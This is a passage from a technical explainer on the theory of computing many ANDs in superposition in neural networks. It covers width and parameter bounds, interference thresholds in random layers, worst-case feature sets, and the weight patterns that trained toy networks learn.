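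Adler and Shavit first choose m′ inputs on which to measure errors, one for each pair on the list, with only that pair's two features active. Each input makes exactly one AND true, so the position of the 1 in the output gives that AND's position on the list.

This choice is essential. In the example, 400,000 features form 80 billion pairs, of which the list contains a million. A network that always outputs zeros would be wrong on only one in 80,000 inputs with two active features. That network contains no information about the list, so a bound that counted errors over all such inputs would be worthless.

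If the network may be wrong on up to a fraction δ of the chosen inputs, with δ below one half, two lists that differ on more than a fraction 2δ of these inputs still need different weights. If the same weights worked for both lists, the network would differ from each list on at most a fraction δ of the inputs, so the lists could differ from each other on at most 2δ.

We still have to show that many lists are this far apart. We can collect such lists greedily by picking any order of the pairs, discarding all orders too similar to it, and picking again from the rest. Each pick discards at most m′!/((1 − 2δ)m′)! orders, so at least ((1 − 2δ)m′)! picks are possible. The logarithm of the number of picks still grows as m′ log m′. If a tenth of the answers may be wrong, the minimum for a million ANDs falls from 18.5 million to 14.5 million bits.

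### Why the all-pairs layer can be narrower

With m features there are about m²/2 pairs. Hänni and colleagues compute the AND of every pair from compressed inputs with a width that grows as √m, which is roughly the fourth root of the number of ANDs. This seems to violate a lower bound that grows as the square root of that number.

The explanation is what the designer has to specify, not a difference in accuracy. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear read-off with an error below one half gives the exact answer after a cut-off.

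To see this, suppose the order of the results does not matter, so we count only the possible sets of pairs. A million ANDs chosen from the 80 billion pairs of 400,000 features take 17.7 million bits to specify, almost as many as before. With 2,000 features there are 1,999,000 pairs, and choosing a million of these takes 2 million bits. If the task is to compute the ANDs of all 1,999,000 pairs, there is one possible set, so the choice takes no bits. Adler and Shavit prove that, for unordered lists, the minimum stays of order m′ log m for a small selection of the pairs and drops to order m′ when the selection is a constant fraction of them.

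The all-pairs task is the extreme case. Every layer that computes all pairs has to do the same thing, so the designer can draw the random weights before knowing what later layers will need.

The ANDs have an order only once they are read off, and Hänni and colleagues do not count the table of read-off weights, which has 1,999,000 rows here. Newgas makes the same choice when training networks on this task, and notes that the model limits the number of neurons but allows many parameters, so it does not come near the theoretical limits.

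Selecting a million of these ANDs and putting them in a given order in a new compressed vector again requires a large weight matrix. This matrix is the product of a compression matrix and the selected rows of the table, like C′A above. Different lists require different products, and a matrix with too few entries cannot represent them all.

The published widths therefore answer several different questions. The table leaves out constant factors, and also the logarithms in the third and fourth rows.

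| Task | Width | Active features | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store m′ features | log m′ | fixed number | each readable with a small error |
| All pairs of m features, each with its own input (Hänni and colleagues) | log⁸m/ε² | fixed number | error below ε on every input |
| All pairs, compressed inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | √m/ε² | fixed number | error below ε on every input |
| Deep circuit, m gates per step (Hänni and colleagues) | m^(2/3)·s² | up to s at each step | error below ε on nearly all inputs |
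| Any ordered list of m′ ANDs, construction (Adler and Shavit) | √m′·log m′ | up to 2 | exact on every input |
| Any ordered list of m′ ANDs, minimum (Adler and Shavit) | √(m′ log m′) | 2 | holds at fixed depth and precision |

The designs in the fourth and fifth rows are the most directly comparable, since both accept arbitrary pairs and pass their results on in compressed form. Adler and Shavit's design, in the fifth row, has the better exponent (1/2 rather than 2/3), but its width includes a factor of s·2^s for additional active features, while the fourth-row design has a factor of only s². Ignoring constants and logarithms, Adler and Shavit's design is narrower with ten active features only when each step has more than about 10¹² gates.

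### Storing a million features in 300 dimensions

The first and last rows of the table differ exponentially. If two of a million features are active, about 300 dimensions are enough to store all the features along random directions and use a cut-off to tell which are active on nearly every input. A network that can compute any list of a million ANDs needs at least a thousand neurons.

There is no contradiction, because the stored vector only has to identify the results for the current input. If at most one of a million ANDs is true, that takes about 20 bits. But the weights have to encode the right response to every possible input. Two weight matrices of width 300, with eight bits per weight, hold 1.4 million bits, less than a tenth of the 18.5 million needed to specify an ordered list.

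More layers could make up the difference. Twenty-six matrices of width 300 hold 18.7 million bits, so the count does not rule out a narrow network with 26 layers. The bound on width therefore needs a fixed depth, whereas the bound on parameters does not, which is one reason Adler and Shavit prefer to count parameters.

Interpretability researchers need to know how many features to look for in a layer. A layer of width d could store a number of features exponential in d if it only had to store them. Hänni and colleagues argue that a network can probably both store and compute with around d² features, which they also give as the information-theoretic limit. For a layer with 4,000 neurons, this is 16 million. They therefore recommend that the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders grow with the square of the width, and note that early dictionaries were smaller than that.

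### One list at a time

The bound applies to a design that has to work for every list, or at least most lists. It sets no minimum size for a network that computes one particular list. If the list pairs feature 1 with feature 2, feature 3 with feature 4, and so on, a short rule describes it, and the counting argument does not rule out a much smaller network. Such lists are rare, since fewer than one in a thousand of the m′! orders can have a description more than ten bits shorter than log₂(m′!). But the features that a real network combines are not a random selection, and they may well follow patterns that a network could use.

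A trained language model computes a single function, so the bound does not directly apply to it. Adler and Shavit argue that the bound applies to the architecture before training, which must be able to learn many different functions. They sketch a possible proof that uses many different shuffles of a training text of r words. If training on any two sufficiently different shuffles produced models with different outputs on enough inputs, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits of parameters. They leave open whether training would produce such models. Models trained on two heavily shuffled texts might well learn much the same thing, such as how often each word occurs.

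The same caution applies to making models smaller. The paper presents its result as a limit on pruning, which removes weights from a trained model, and on distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Shi and colleagues reply that applying the result this way would first require showing that the model's task and parameters satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Compressing a finished model only requires preserving the function it has learned, and the theorem gives no minimum size for that.

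## How accuracy fails as more features become active

All the constructions so far need sparse inputs, and each becomes less accurate or less efficient as more features become active. The error of a random ReLU layer grows in proportion to s, and the width of Adler and Shavit's network grows by a factor of s·2^s. These formulas leave out constants, so they can't be used to calculate when a particular layer stops working. Li and colleagues calculate this point, constants included, for a simpler case, a single layer of threshold units that all read the same stored vector.

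The result is about the number of dimensions in the stored vector. The arrangement doesn't reduce the number of nonlinear units, since every AND still has its own, which means about half a trillion units for a million features. The result does show how crowded a vector can become before simple units misread it.

### Noise against margin

Each of the m features gets a random direction with Gaussian coordinates, and each input activates exactly s features, chosen at random. The unit for features i and j adds their read-offs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. Without interference, the sum would be 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is, and 0 if neither is. The obvious choice for θ is therefore 3/2, midway between 1 and 2.

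Interference gives every read-off an error of typical size σ = √(s/d), and these errors behave almost like independent draws from a normal distribution. For all half a trillion outputs to be right, three things must hold:

- the largest active read-off plus the largest inactive one stays below θ
- the two smallest active read-offs add up to more than θ
- the two largest inactive read-offs add up to less than θ

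Five numbers therefore decide whether the whole layer is right.

To estimate these numbers, we need the largest of N normal draws. A draw exceeds x standard deviations with a probability of roughly e^(−x²/2), so about one in N exceeds √(2 ln N). Let

λ₁ = √(2 ln s) and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − s)).

The largest error is then about σλ₁ among the active features and σλ₀ among the inactive ones. The first two conditions become

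1 + σ(λ₁ + λ₀) < θ and 2 − 2σλ₁ > θ.

The third is easier to meet and can be ignored here.

With θ = 3/2, the first condition is stricter because there are many more inactive features than active ones. It requires σ(λ₁ + λ₀) < 1/2, so d must exceed 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)².

Raising θ helps. At the midpoint, the pairs with one active feature run out of margin while the pairs with two still have some to spare. The two margins, θ − 1 and 2 − θ, always add up to 1, so the best threshold divides this total in proportion to the largest error on each side. Adding the two conditions gives σ(3λ₁ + λ₀) < 1, or

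d > s(3λ₁ + λ₀)²,

and the best threshold is θ = 3/2 + σ(λ₀ − λ₁)/2. For a million features with 100 active, it is about 1.58 at the smallest sufficient d. This small shift reduces the required dimensions from 27,500 to 20,600.

The best threshold needs fewer dimensions than the midpoint, and the difference grows with the number of features, m. When ln s is negligible beside ln m, the midpoint needs four times as many dimensions. For a given d and s, the midpoint then allows only about the fourth root of the number of features that the best threshold allows.

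### Two meanings of "almost no errors"

The derivation above requires every output to be right with high probability. Another possible criterion is that the expected number of wrong outputs is close to zero. This implies the first criterion, but the first does not always imply it.

The expected number of errors depends only on how often each unit fails. There are s(m − s) pairs with one active feature, and the error of each sum has a standard deviation of √2·σ. For the expected number of false positives to be small, the margin has to exceed

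√2·σ·√(λ₁² + λ₀²),

which is larger than σ(λ₁ + λ₀) unless λ₁ and λ₀ are equal. The same calculation for pairs with two active features gives 2σλ₁, as before. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting four formulas are sharp for large s and m/s: the criterion holds just above the stated dimension and fails just below it.

| Criterion | θ | Dimensions needed | m = 10⁶, s = 10 | m = 10⁶, s = 100 |
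|---|---|---|---|---|
| every output right, with high probability | 3/2 | 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2,200 | 27,500 |
| every output right, with high probability | best | s(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 1,400 | 20,600 |
| expected number of errors near zero | 3/2 | 8s(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 2,600 | 29,500 |
| expected number of errors near zero | best | 2s(√2·λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 1,500 | 21,500 |

The numbers in the last two columns are first-order estimates. When ln s is negligible compared with ln m, the four formulas approach 8, 2, 16 and 4 times s ln m, in table order.

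The criteria differ because the units share their inputs. With 100 of a million features active, there are about 100 million pairs with one active feature, but only 100 active read-offs and a million inactive ones. An expected count is the same as if each pair had two errors of its own. If the active feature's error is plotted on one axis and the inactive feature's on the other, 100 million independent pairs of errors would fill a disc with a radius of 6.07 standard deviations, and the two errors could add up to 8.58. The actual errors fill a rectangle that extends to 3.03 on the active feature's axis and 5.26 on the inactive feature's, so their sum reaches only 8.29. Li and colleagues call the disc the ball and the rectangle the box.

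The part of the disc outside the rectangle corresponds to rare inputs with many false ANDs. At 29,500 dimensions and θ = 3/2, a false AND needs two read-off errors that add up to about 8.6 standard deviations, most likely 4.3 from each. Only about one input in 1,100 has an error that large in any of its 100 active read-offs. But on such an input, about nine of the million inactive read-offs also have errors that large, and each produces a false AND with the same active feature. These inputs raise the average number of false ANDs above what most inputs have.

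If no two ANDs had a feature in common, the criteria would agree. Li and colleagues also examine an intermediate case, in which each active feature is paired in ANDs with a separate set of inactive partners. Sharing matters only when each active feature has more partners than there are active features.

Computing fewer ANDs also leaves fewer chances for error. Suppose each of a million features appears in five ANDs, as in the example for Adler and Shavit's construction. With 100 active features, about 500 of the listed pairs have one active member, compared with 100 million if every pair is computed. At the midpoint threshold, about 9,900 dimensions are enough, instead of 27,500.

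### What a fixed layer does when activity doubles

A network cannot add dimensions when an input has many active features. Suppose a layer has 20,600 dimensions, a million features, and a threshold of 1.577, which suits 100 active features. The error rate of a single unit then gives the expected number of mistakes when more or fewer features are active.

| Active features | True ANDs | False positives | Missed ANDs |
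|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 3,500 | 25 |
| 400 | 79,800 | 690,000 | 1,300 |

Doubling the number of active features from 100 to 200 produces about 10,000 times as many false positives. The typical interference grows only by a factor of √2, but the errors come from the far tail of a normal distribution, where probability falls very quickly with distance from the mean. With 400 active features, there are almost nine false positives for every true AND. Adjusting the threshold would not help much, because even at the best one, 200 active features need about 45,000 dimensions.

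Active features that the units never read also increase the number of dimensions needed. Li and colleagues prove that other independent random directions in the stored vector increase the factor s in front of each formula but leave λ₁ and λ₀ unchanged. If 300 features are active in addition to the 100 that the units read, the requirement quadruples to about 82,500 dimensions.

The outputs also need space if a later layer is to use them. With 100 active features, 4,950 ANDs are true. By the paper's formula, storing them along random directions in a new vector takes about 650,000 dimensions if threshold units are to detect which of the half a trillion ANDs are true. That is over thirty times as many dimensions as the input vector needs.

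### Recovering features before combining them

Finding out which single features are active is easier than computing their ANDs directly. A unit that reads one feature only has to separate the smallest active read-off, about 1 − σλ₁, from the largest inactive one, about σλ₀. This requires

d > s(λ₁ + λ₀)²,

or about 6,900 dimensions for 100 active features out of a million. Direct conjunction needs three times as many.

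The difference comes from the active features, because three extreme active errors matter for ANDs and only one matters for single features. The threshold for an AND must lie between a sum that includes the largest active read-off and the sum of the two smallest active read-offs. For an AND of r features, the factor 3 in front of λ₁ becomes 2r − 1, so triples need about 41,700 dimensions. The relative disadvantage of ANDs shrinks as m grows, because λ₀ then outweighs the other terms.

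A network could therefore use a first layer of thresholds to recover the features exactly and a second layer to combine them. This would need only 6,900 dimensions, but also a million extra units, one for each feature. The error-correction layers involve the same trade-off.

An OR of two features is harder to read than an AND. It is true for every pair with one active feature, and these pairs must be distinguished from the half a trillion pairs with none. Errors on two inactive features can raise the reading of a false OR, and an error on a third inactive feature can lower the reading of a true one. The condition becomes d > s(λ₁ + 3λ₀)², or about 35,400 dimensions in the example.

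These figures all assume random directions and a single layer of thresholds, so none of them is a minimum for the task itself. Li and colleagues compare them with iterative methods from statistics, which recover a typical set of active features from about 2s ln(m − s) dimensions, or 2,800 in the example.

With an unrestricted way of storing the features, 2s numbers are enough. To see this, number the features from 1 to m and form the polynomial

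p(y) = the product of (y − l)² over all active features l.

The polynomial p(y) is 0 at y = i if feature i is active and at least 1 if it is not. Features i and j are therefore both active exactly when p(i) + p(j) is below 1/2. This sum is a weighted combination of the polynomial's coefficients, plus a constant, so one threshold unit can check whether it is below 1/2. With 100 active features, there are 200 coefficients to store, but some have over a thousand digits, and a tiny relative error in one of these would ruin the result.

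### Simulations with a trillion features

Simulating such a layer directly would require storing all its directions. Li and colleagues avoid this by deriving the exact joint distribution of the read-offs. They then sample only the active read-offs and the few most extreme inactive ones, which is enough to decide whether every output is right.

In one simulation, 1,024 of 1,024⁴ (about a trillion) features were active. The stored vector had 369,072 dimensions, slightly more than the 355,000 that the first-order formula gives for the best threshold. Every output was right in 3,984 of 4,096 draws with the shifted threshold, but in only 2 with the midpoint threshold. At 164,032 dimensions, no rule for computing ANDs succeeded in any draw, but recovery of single features succeeded in 4,056.

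The first-order formula is less accurate at smaller sizes because √(2 ln N) overestimates the largest of N normal draws. For N = 100 it gives 3.0, while the average is 2.5. Li and colleagues therefore also use the value that one draw in N exceeds on average, which is 2.3 for N = 100. For 100 active features out of a million, this lowers the threshold from 20,600 to 13,800 dimensions. But 13,800 is only the middle of a gradual transition, and about 15 per cent of inputs come out entirely right there, compared with about 90 per cent at 20,600.

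The gap between the two criteria was largest in a simulation with 1,024⁶⁴ features, or about 10¹⁹³. At one and a half times the refined dimension for the midpoint threshold, all 4,096 draws were correct, yet the expected number of wrong outputs was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Almost all of that expected number comes from inputs that will never occur in practice. For example, an active read-off that is 20 standard deviations too high has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁶, but it would produce more than 10¹⁰³ false ANDs. Li and colleagues describe feature counts of this size as a stress test for the theory.

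The same effect appears with a trillion features, and it can mislead anyone who estimates error rates by sampling. In the simulation with 369,072 dimensions, the average number of errors over the 4,096 draws was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.011. The exact value is 0.33, about five times as large. The sampled average was too low because the draws included too few of the rare bad inputs.

Averaging over the outputs also hides failures. At 273,387 dimensions, 85 per cent of draws contained at least one error, but the expected share of wrong outputs was only 7 × 10⁻²², because nearly all pairs contain no active feature. Li and colleagues prove that the share of wrong outputs approaches zero as long as d grows faster than s, regardless of the number of features.

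### The worst possible set of active features

The analysis so far assumes that the active features are chosen at random. An adversary who knows the directions can instead pick features whose overlaps all have the same sign, which makes the interference grow in proportion to s rather than √s.

Suppose one of an AND unit's two features is active in the layer with a million features and 20,600 dimensions, and the adversary activates the 99 other features whose directions align best with the unit's weights. The unit's input is then about 4.9 instead of 1. For this one unit to still give the correct output at the midpoint threshold, the stored vector would need about 1.2 million dimensions, which is more than the million needed to give every feature its own dimension. With 10 active features, it would need about 13,000 dimensions if the adversary chooses them, compared with 2,200 for random sets.

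Li and colleagues prove that when s of m features are active and s is much smaller than m, the number of dimensions needed to handle every possible set of active features grows as s² log m, up to constant factors. For random sets, it grows as s log m.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* finds the same gap when recovering single features. If each feature is active independently with the same small probability, a layer of ReLUs can identify the active ones for s up to about d/log m, provided the directions have small overlaps and cover the space evenly. The layer can be guaranteed to succeed on every set of active features only if s is at most of order √d.

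The paper also gives an exact test for the worst case, assuming all directions have length 1. When a feature is absent, other features can raise its read-off by at most the sum of its s largest positive overlaps with them. When it is present, they can lower its read-off by at most the summed sizes of its s − 1 most negative overlaps. Every feature has a suitable threshold exactly when these two amounts add up to less than 1 for each feature. This is easy to check, whereas the corresponding condition in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse data from few measurements, is hard to verify.

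A million random directions in 20,600 dimensions pass this test for up to about 15 active features. By the first-order formula, recovery in the same vector works for random sets of up to about 280 active features.

Better directions can narrow the gap. In an equiangular tight frame, all overlaps have the same size, the smallest the Welch bound permits. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* determines the exact number of active features for which such a frame guarantees recovery, which is roughly 70 for a frame of about this size. The paper illustrates the difference between typical and worst cases with a frame of 50 features in 25 dimensions, which guarantees recovery for only three active features but succeeds with six in the example shown.

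No choice of directions avoids the quadratic growth. Garg and colleagues prove this for linear read-offs, using the same kind of interference table as Borobia and colleagues. The table's rank is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a table with 1s on the diagonal and only very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes noticeably.

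The features form a graph in which a line joins any two that interfere. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, implies that if every large group of features contains a line, there must be many lines in total. Some read-off therefore picks up noticeable interference from at least 2s other features, and at least s of these contributions have the same sign. Activating those s features together pushes the error above the permitted limit.

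Garg and colleagues extend the bound to binary features and read-offs that only have to fall on the right side of a threshold. Adding a bias and a nonlinearity to each read-off therefore hardly reduces the number of dimensions needed in the worst case, though it helps much more when the active features are random.

### Correlated and learned directions

Trained networks probably match neither the random case nor the worst case. A contract in French will activate many legal and French features together, so the features active in text are not a random set. But nobody chooses them to maximize interference either, and training may adapt the feature directions to the combinations that occur.

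Suppose that a million features fall into groups of 1,000 and that an input activates 100 features from one group. If the directions within each group are perpendicular, the active features no longer interfere with each other, so every active read-off is exactly 1. Only the read-offs of inactive features in other groups still have errors. The condition for computing all the ANDs becomes d > sλ₀², so about 2,800 dimensions are enough instead of 20,600.

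Slightly less favourable feature directions can greatly reduce accuracy. In 20,600 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 0.007, with a random sign. If all directions within a group instead overlap by +0.01, 100 active features add 1 to the read-off of every absent feature in their group. At a threshold of 1.58, the layer would then output true for every AND within the group.

Different read-off vectors can fix this. Garg and colleagues construct features whose directions all point almost the same way, with pairwise cosines above 0.99, yet each feature can still be read accurately. The directions share a large component, and the read-off vectors are nearly perpendicular to it. This works because only the overlap between one feature's read-off vector and another feature's direction matters. However, the vectors in this example are about ten times as long as before. If all directions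 and read-off vectors have lengths close to 1, accurate reading again requires nearly perpendicular directions.

Part of the theory also holds for non-Gaussian directions. Li and colleagues prove that at the midpoint threshold, the chance of a false positive for a pair with one active member is roughly e^(−d/(16s)) for a wide range of random coordinates, including random signs, so the criterion based on expected errors carries over. They leave open whether the criterion that every output be right also carries over, since it depends on how the errors occur together. They also do not know whether directions adapted to the typical combinations of active features could reduce the requirement from s log m to about s.

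The rule that five numbers determine the result holds for any directions, learned or random, as long as each unit adds one read-off per feature and all units use the same threshold. Li and colleagues propose using it to test trained networks by fitting a read-off vector for each feature to the network's learned weights, then checking whether the few most extreme read-offs predict which inputs the network gets wrong.

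## What trained networks learn when asked for ANDs

The constructions so far show that suitable weights exist. Shi and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that training will find them, and that training may produce other weights that do the same job. In two studies, researchers trained small networks on ANDs and worked out the solutions from the learned weights. When Newgas trained networks on all-pairs AND, every neuron contributed to every result. Adler and colleagues trained networks on single formulas made of ANDs and found codewords like those in Adler and Shavit's hand-built design.

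### A network for 4,950 ANDs

Newgas's networks have 100 Boolean inputs, a layer of ReLU neurons (usually 1,000), and a linear read-off for each pair of inputs. All the weights are trained, including those of the read-offs. Each training input has exactly s randomly chosen features active, usually three. Each feature has its own input and each AND has its own output, but the ANDs have to share neurons in the layer between them, with about five ANDs per neuron at the usual width.

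With three active features, 3 of the 4,950 pairs have both members active, 291 have one, and 4,656 have none. A network that always outputs 0 would therefore have a mean squared error of only 0.0006, so Newgas weighted the errors to make each of the three groups contribute equally to the loss. Training also included weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

### Two weights and four classes of neurons

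After training, each neuron's 100 input weights took only two values, typically 0.1 and −0.25, with about three quarters at the higher value. Only the signs and ratio of the two values matter, because the read-off can rescale the outputs. The average weight is close to zero, so other active features barely shift a neuron's input on average. Newgas found no pattern in which features got which weight.

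The random groups of Hänni and colleagues also use two weight values, 1 and 0, but most of the weights are 0. The trained layer has no zero weights, so every neuron responds to every feature.

To see how this layer computes the AND of features 1 and 2, we can sort the neurons by the weights they give to these two features:

- class A gives both the upper weight (about 562 of 1,000 neurons)
- class B1 gives only feature 1 the upper weight (about 188)
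- class B2 gives only feature 2 the upper weight (about 188)
- class C gives both the lower weight (about 62)

If p is the proportion of upper weights, class C makes up (1 − p)² of the neurons. The paper prints p(1 − p), but then the four shares would not add up to 1.

The next table shows what a neuron in each class outputs when no other feature is active. The bias is 0.05, which Newgas chose for illustration.

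| Output | Neither active | Only feature 1 | Only feature 2 | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| class B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| class B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| read-off, 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The read-off averages the outputs within each class, adds the averages for A and C, subtracts those for B1 and B2, and multiplies the result by 4. The last row is exactly the AND. Newgas found that the trained read-offs closely match this combination.

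Class C counts in favour of the AND, even though either feature turns its neurons off, because it corrects the total when both features are absent. In that case, the other three classes add up to 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05 = −0.05, and class C brings the total back to 0. Class C has so few neurons that each needs a large read-off weight.

The zeros in the last row do not depend on these particular numbers. As in the layer with random signs, the weight of an absent feature has no effect, so the added and subtracted classes cancel on average, regardless of which other features are active.

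Three features divide the neurons into eight classes, and a read-off can combine them to compute any Boolean function of the three features. The rarest class contains one neuron in 64, or about 16 of 1,000, which is one reason the error grows quickly with the number of features.

### How large the error is

Other active features still add scatter, which is easy to calculate when exactly three features are active. A neuron with the weights and bias above outputs 0.35 if it gives all three the upper weight, since 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. With one lower weight the sum is 0, and with more it is negative, so the neuron outputs 0 in both cases.

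If features 1 and 2 are both active, three quarters of the class A neurons output 0.35 and all other neurons output 0. The average for class A is 0.26, so the right multiplier is about 3.8 instead of 4. The following table gives the typical error of one read-off in a layer of 1,000 neurons, assuming upper and lower weights are randomly distributed. For comparison, it shows random groups with p = 0.1, where each pair shares ten neurons on average.

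| Active members of the pair | Learned two-valued weights | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| one | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| both | 0.02 | 0.14 |

If the three cases count equally, as in Newgas's loss, the learned design has a mean squared error of about 0.005, a fifth of the random groups' error. Rescaling the random groups' read-offs and adding a constant would reduce their error, but it would still be more than twice the learned design's.

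This result depends on the reweighted loss. If every pair counted equally, the learned design would have a mean squared error of about 0.012, twenty times that of a network that always outputs 0. Training on that unweighted average would therefore have shrunk the read-offs almost to zero.

For larger s, Newgas estimates the variance in four steps.

1. Each of about s other active features adds u (the upper weight) to a neuron's input with probability p, and l (the lower weight) otherwise. The input therefore has a variance of (u − l)²·s·p(1 − p).
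2. The ReLU multiplies this variance by some constant β. For a normally distributed input centred on the ReLU's bend, β is about 1/3.
3. The multiplier of 4 has to grow to about 4√s. The four classes differ only by fixed shifts in their input, and as the inputs spread out, fewer neurons are close enough to the bend for these shifts to matter.
4. Averaging within a class divides the variance by the number of neurons in it. Adding up the four classes gives a factor of 1/(d·p²(1 − p)²).

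The result is

variance ≈ 16β(u − l)²·s²/(p(1 − p)·d).

This is of order s²/d. With the learned values and β = 1/3, the typical error is about 1.9·s/√d, compared with 2.8·s/√d for the random Gaussian layer, so training improves the constant but not the growth rate. These steps are approximate, since Newgas assumes that the ReLU's effect is a constant factor and treats the neurons' noise as independent. Newgas says that both the analysis and the range of sparsity levels tested are incomplete. The paper does not explain why training settles on these particular weights and proportions.

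### When would sparse groups be better?

For random groups, the same method gives a variance of order s/(dp), which becomes s/(√d·log²m) with Hänni and colleagues' choice of p = log²m/√d. Newgas concludes that the dense layer is more efficient as long as s grows more slowly than √d/log²m. Beyond that point, the sparse design would be better.

This comparison counts only the scatter. Random groups also have a mean error of about sp when one member of a pair is active. At the crossover point, s = √d/log²m = 1/p, this error is already as large as the signal, so the sparse design has less scatter only where its read-off no longer works.

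Below the crossover, the sparse design's mean error also makes it less accurate than the dense layer once pairs share more than about four neurons. The square of that mean error is s²p², while the dense layer's variance is about 3.5·s²/d. Both grow as s², so their ratio depends only on dp², the number of neurons that a pair shares. But each neuron in the sparse design has little interference, which makes a guarantee for every allowed input easier to prove.

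At the size Newgas trained, with 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the formula gives p = 0.67 using natural logarithms. Each neuron would then take input from about two thirds of the features, so the layer would not be sparse.

Uncompressed inputs also help the dense solution, because the 97 inactive features add no noise. If the inputs had small errors, a dense neuron would add up the errors of all 100 features.

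### What happens with ten active features

With about ten or more active features, training often failed to find the two-valued design, especially in layers with no more than 100 neurons. Newgas observed two fallbacks. In one, the network outputs roughly 0.4(x₁ + x₂) for each pair, which is a linear sum rather than a logical operation. In the other, the input weights stay at their random starting values and the network relies entirely on the read-offs.

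The number 0.4 follows from the loss. If the output is a(x₁ + x₂), the errors are 0, a and 1 − 2a when zero, one and two of the features are active. With equal weight on each case, the sum of squares a² + (1 − 2a)² is smallest at a = 0.4. The mean squared error is then 0.067, a typical error of 0.26. For 100 neurons and ten active features, the formula above gives the two-valued design a typical error of about 1.9. The sum is therefore far better at this size, even though it never meets the standard that makes ANDs difficult. With 1,000 neurons and three active features, the two-valued design is clearly better.

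With 50 active features and 100 neurons, Newgas found weights spread more evenly over a range, and the class C neurons no longer had positive read-off weights. The two-valued pattern was also less clean when Newgas trained on inputs with different numbers of active features, probably because different values suit different levels of activity. Newgas does not expect the exact pattern to occur outside toy models.

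The output layer, which reads off the ANDs, has 10,000 outputs, one for every ordered pair of features, including each feature paired with itself. It has ten million weights, while the ReLU layer has only 100,000 input weights. Newgas intends the read-offs to represent later layers that need a large share of the ANDs. The results therefore show what networks learn when they have few neurons but many parameters.

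### Codewords in networks trained on a formula

Adler and colleagues began by asking whether training ever produces anything like Adler and Shavit's construction, in which each AND has its own codeword of neurons. Most of their networks have one hidden layer and a single output that indicates whether a Boolean formula is true. A typical formula is an OR of several clauses, each of which is an AND of a few variables.

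In the hand-built version, the codeword is visible in the weight matrix. If the neurons for x₃ AND x₆ are numbers 4 and 10, then columns 3 and 6 of the matrix both have a 1 in rows 4 and 10 and a 0 everywhere else. A trained matrix has uneven weights, so Adler and colleagues look only at whether each weight is positive, negative or zero. A neuron belongs to a clause's codeword if all of the clause's variables have positive weights, the bias is negative, and the neuron has a positive weight on the output. Such a neuron computes a soft AND, since its input outweighs the negative bias only if enough of the clause's variables are present. This method needs only the weights, not activations or an additional trained model.

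A single match proves little, because some would occur by chance. If the signs were random, four variables would all have positive weights in one neuron out of 16, so the 64 combinations of eight clauses and eight neurons would contain about four matches. Adler and colleagues counted the patterns and found them much more often than random signs would produce. They also followed the signs during training and saw the codewords form gradually from random starting weights. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, adds that the codewords appear closely in step with the improvement in accuracy.

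Networks trained on other kinds of formula learned similar codewords. One surprising case was an AND of ORs, such as (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄), where the network did not compute the ORs. By De Morgan's laws, this formula is false exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both absent or x₃ and x₄ are both absent, which is again an OR of ANDs. A neuron can detect that x₁ and x₂ are both absent by computing ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and a negative output weight then makes the network output false.

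The signs of the weights are harder to read when the inputs are compressed, because each weight then combines the effects of many features and its sign no longer reflects the effect of a single variable. Adler and colleagues propose treating each weight matrix as the product of two others. The first separates the features of the previous layer, and the second writes each feature into the codewords that the next layer needs. If we can undo the separating step, we can read the signs of the second matrix. They tried this on networks with an additional input layer, and describe both this work and their work on networks with several outputs as preliminary.

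### As many clauses as neurons

Adler and colleagues tested networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons and found that errors grow as the number of clauses reaches the number of neurons. They attribute this to each clause needing its own pattern of signs, because too many patterns can't fit into the matrix without interfering with each other. They also found that the networks have no fallback method once codewords stop working.

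A network limited to about as many clauses as it has neurons could instead give each clause its own neuron. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not really achieve superposition. The experiments show that training can spread an AND over a codeword and use a neuron for several clauses, but not that this lets the network compute many more ANDs than it has neurons.

Kong and colleagues examined a small case in which the formula has eight clauses of four variables each, with no variable used twice, and the network has eight neurons. One neuron per clause would be enough, but the trained network reached a test accuracy of only 78.7 per cent. Its weights contained clear codewords for four of the eight clauses.

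Suppose a neuron is used for two four-variable clauses that share no variables. It has a weight of 1 on each of the eight variables and a bias of −3, so it outputs 1 when exactly four of them are active. Only two of the 70 possible sets of four are complete clauses. For the other 68, such as two variables from each clause, the neuron's output is wrong and other neurons have to correct it.

To reduce such conflicts, Kong and colleagues split each neuron into two, gave each new neuron half of the inputs, and trained the network further. They removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same.

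| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original | 8 | 78.7% |
| split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| split so that each clause stays together | 16 | 99.4% |

After the split that kept clauses together, all eight clauses had clear codewords. The random split also helped, even though it used no information about which variables belong together. Two clauses conflict in a neuron only if that neuron takes input from all eight of their variables. After a random split, each new neuron has about a 1/2⁸ chance of receiving all eight. The split also doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of conflicts falls to 1/128 of its previous value.

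But a random split can separate the variables of a single clause. A clause's four variables stay together in only about one original neuron in ten, so with eight neurons, about 40 per cent of the clauses have no neuron that takes input from all four. This may explain most of the difference between the two splits.

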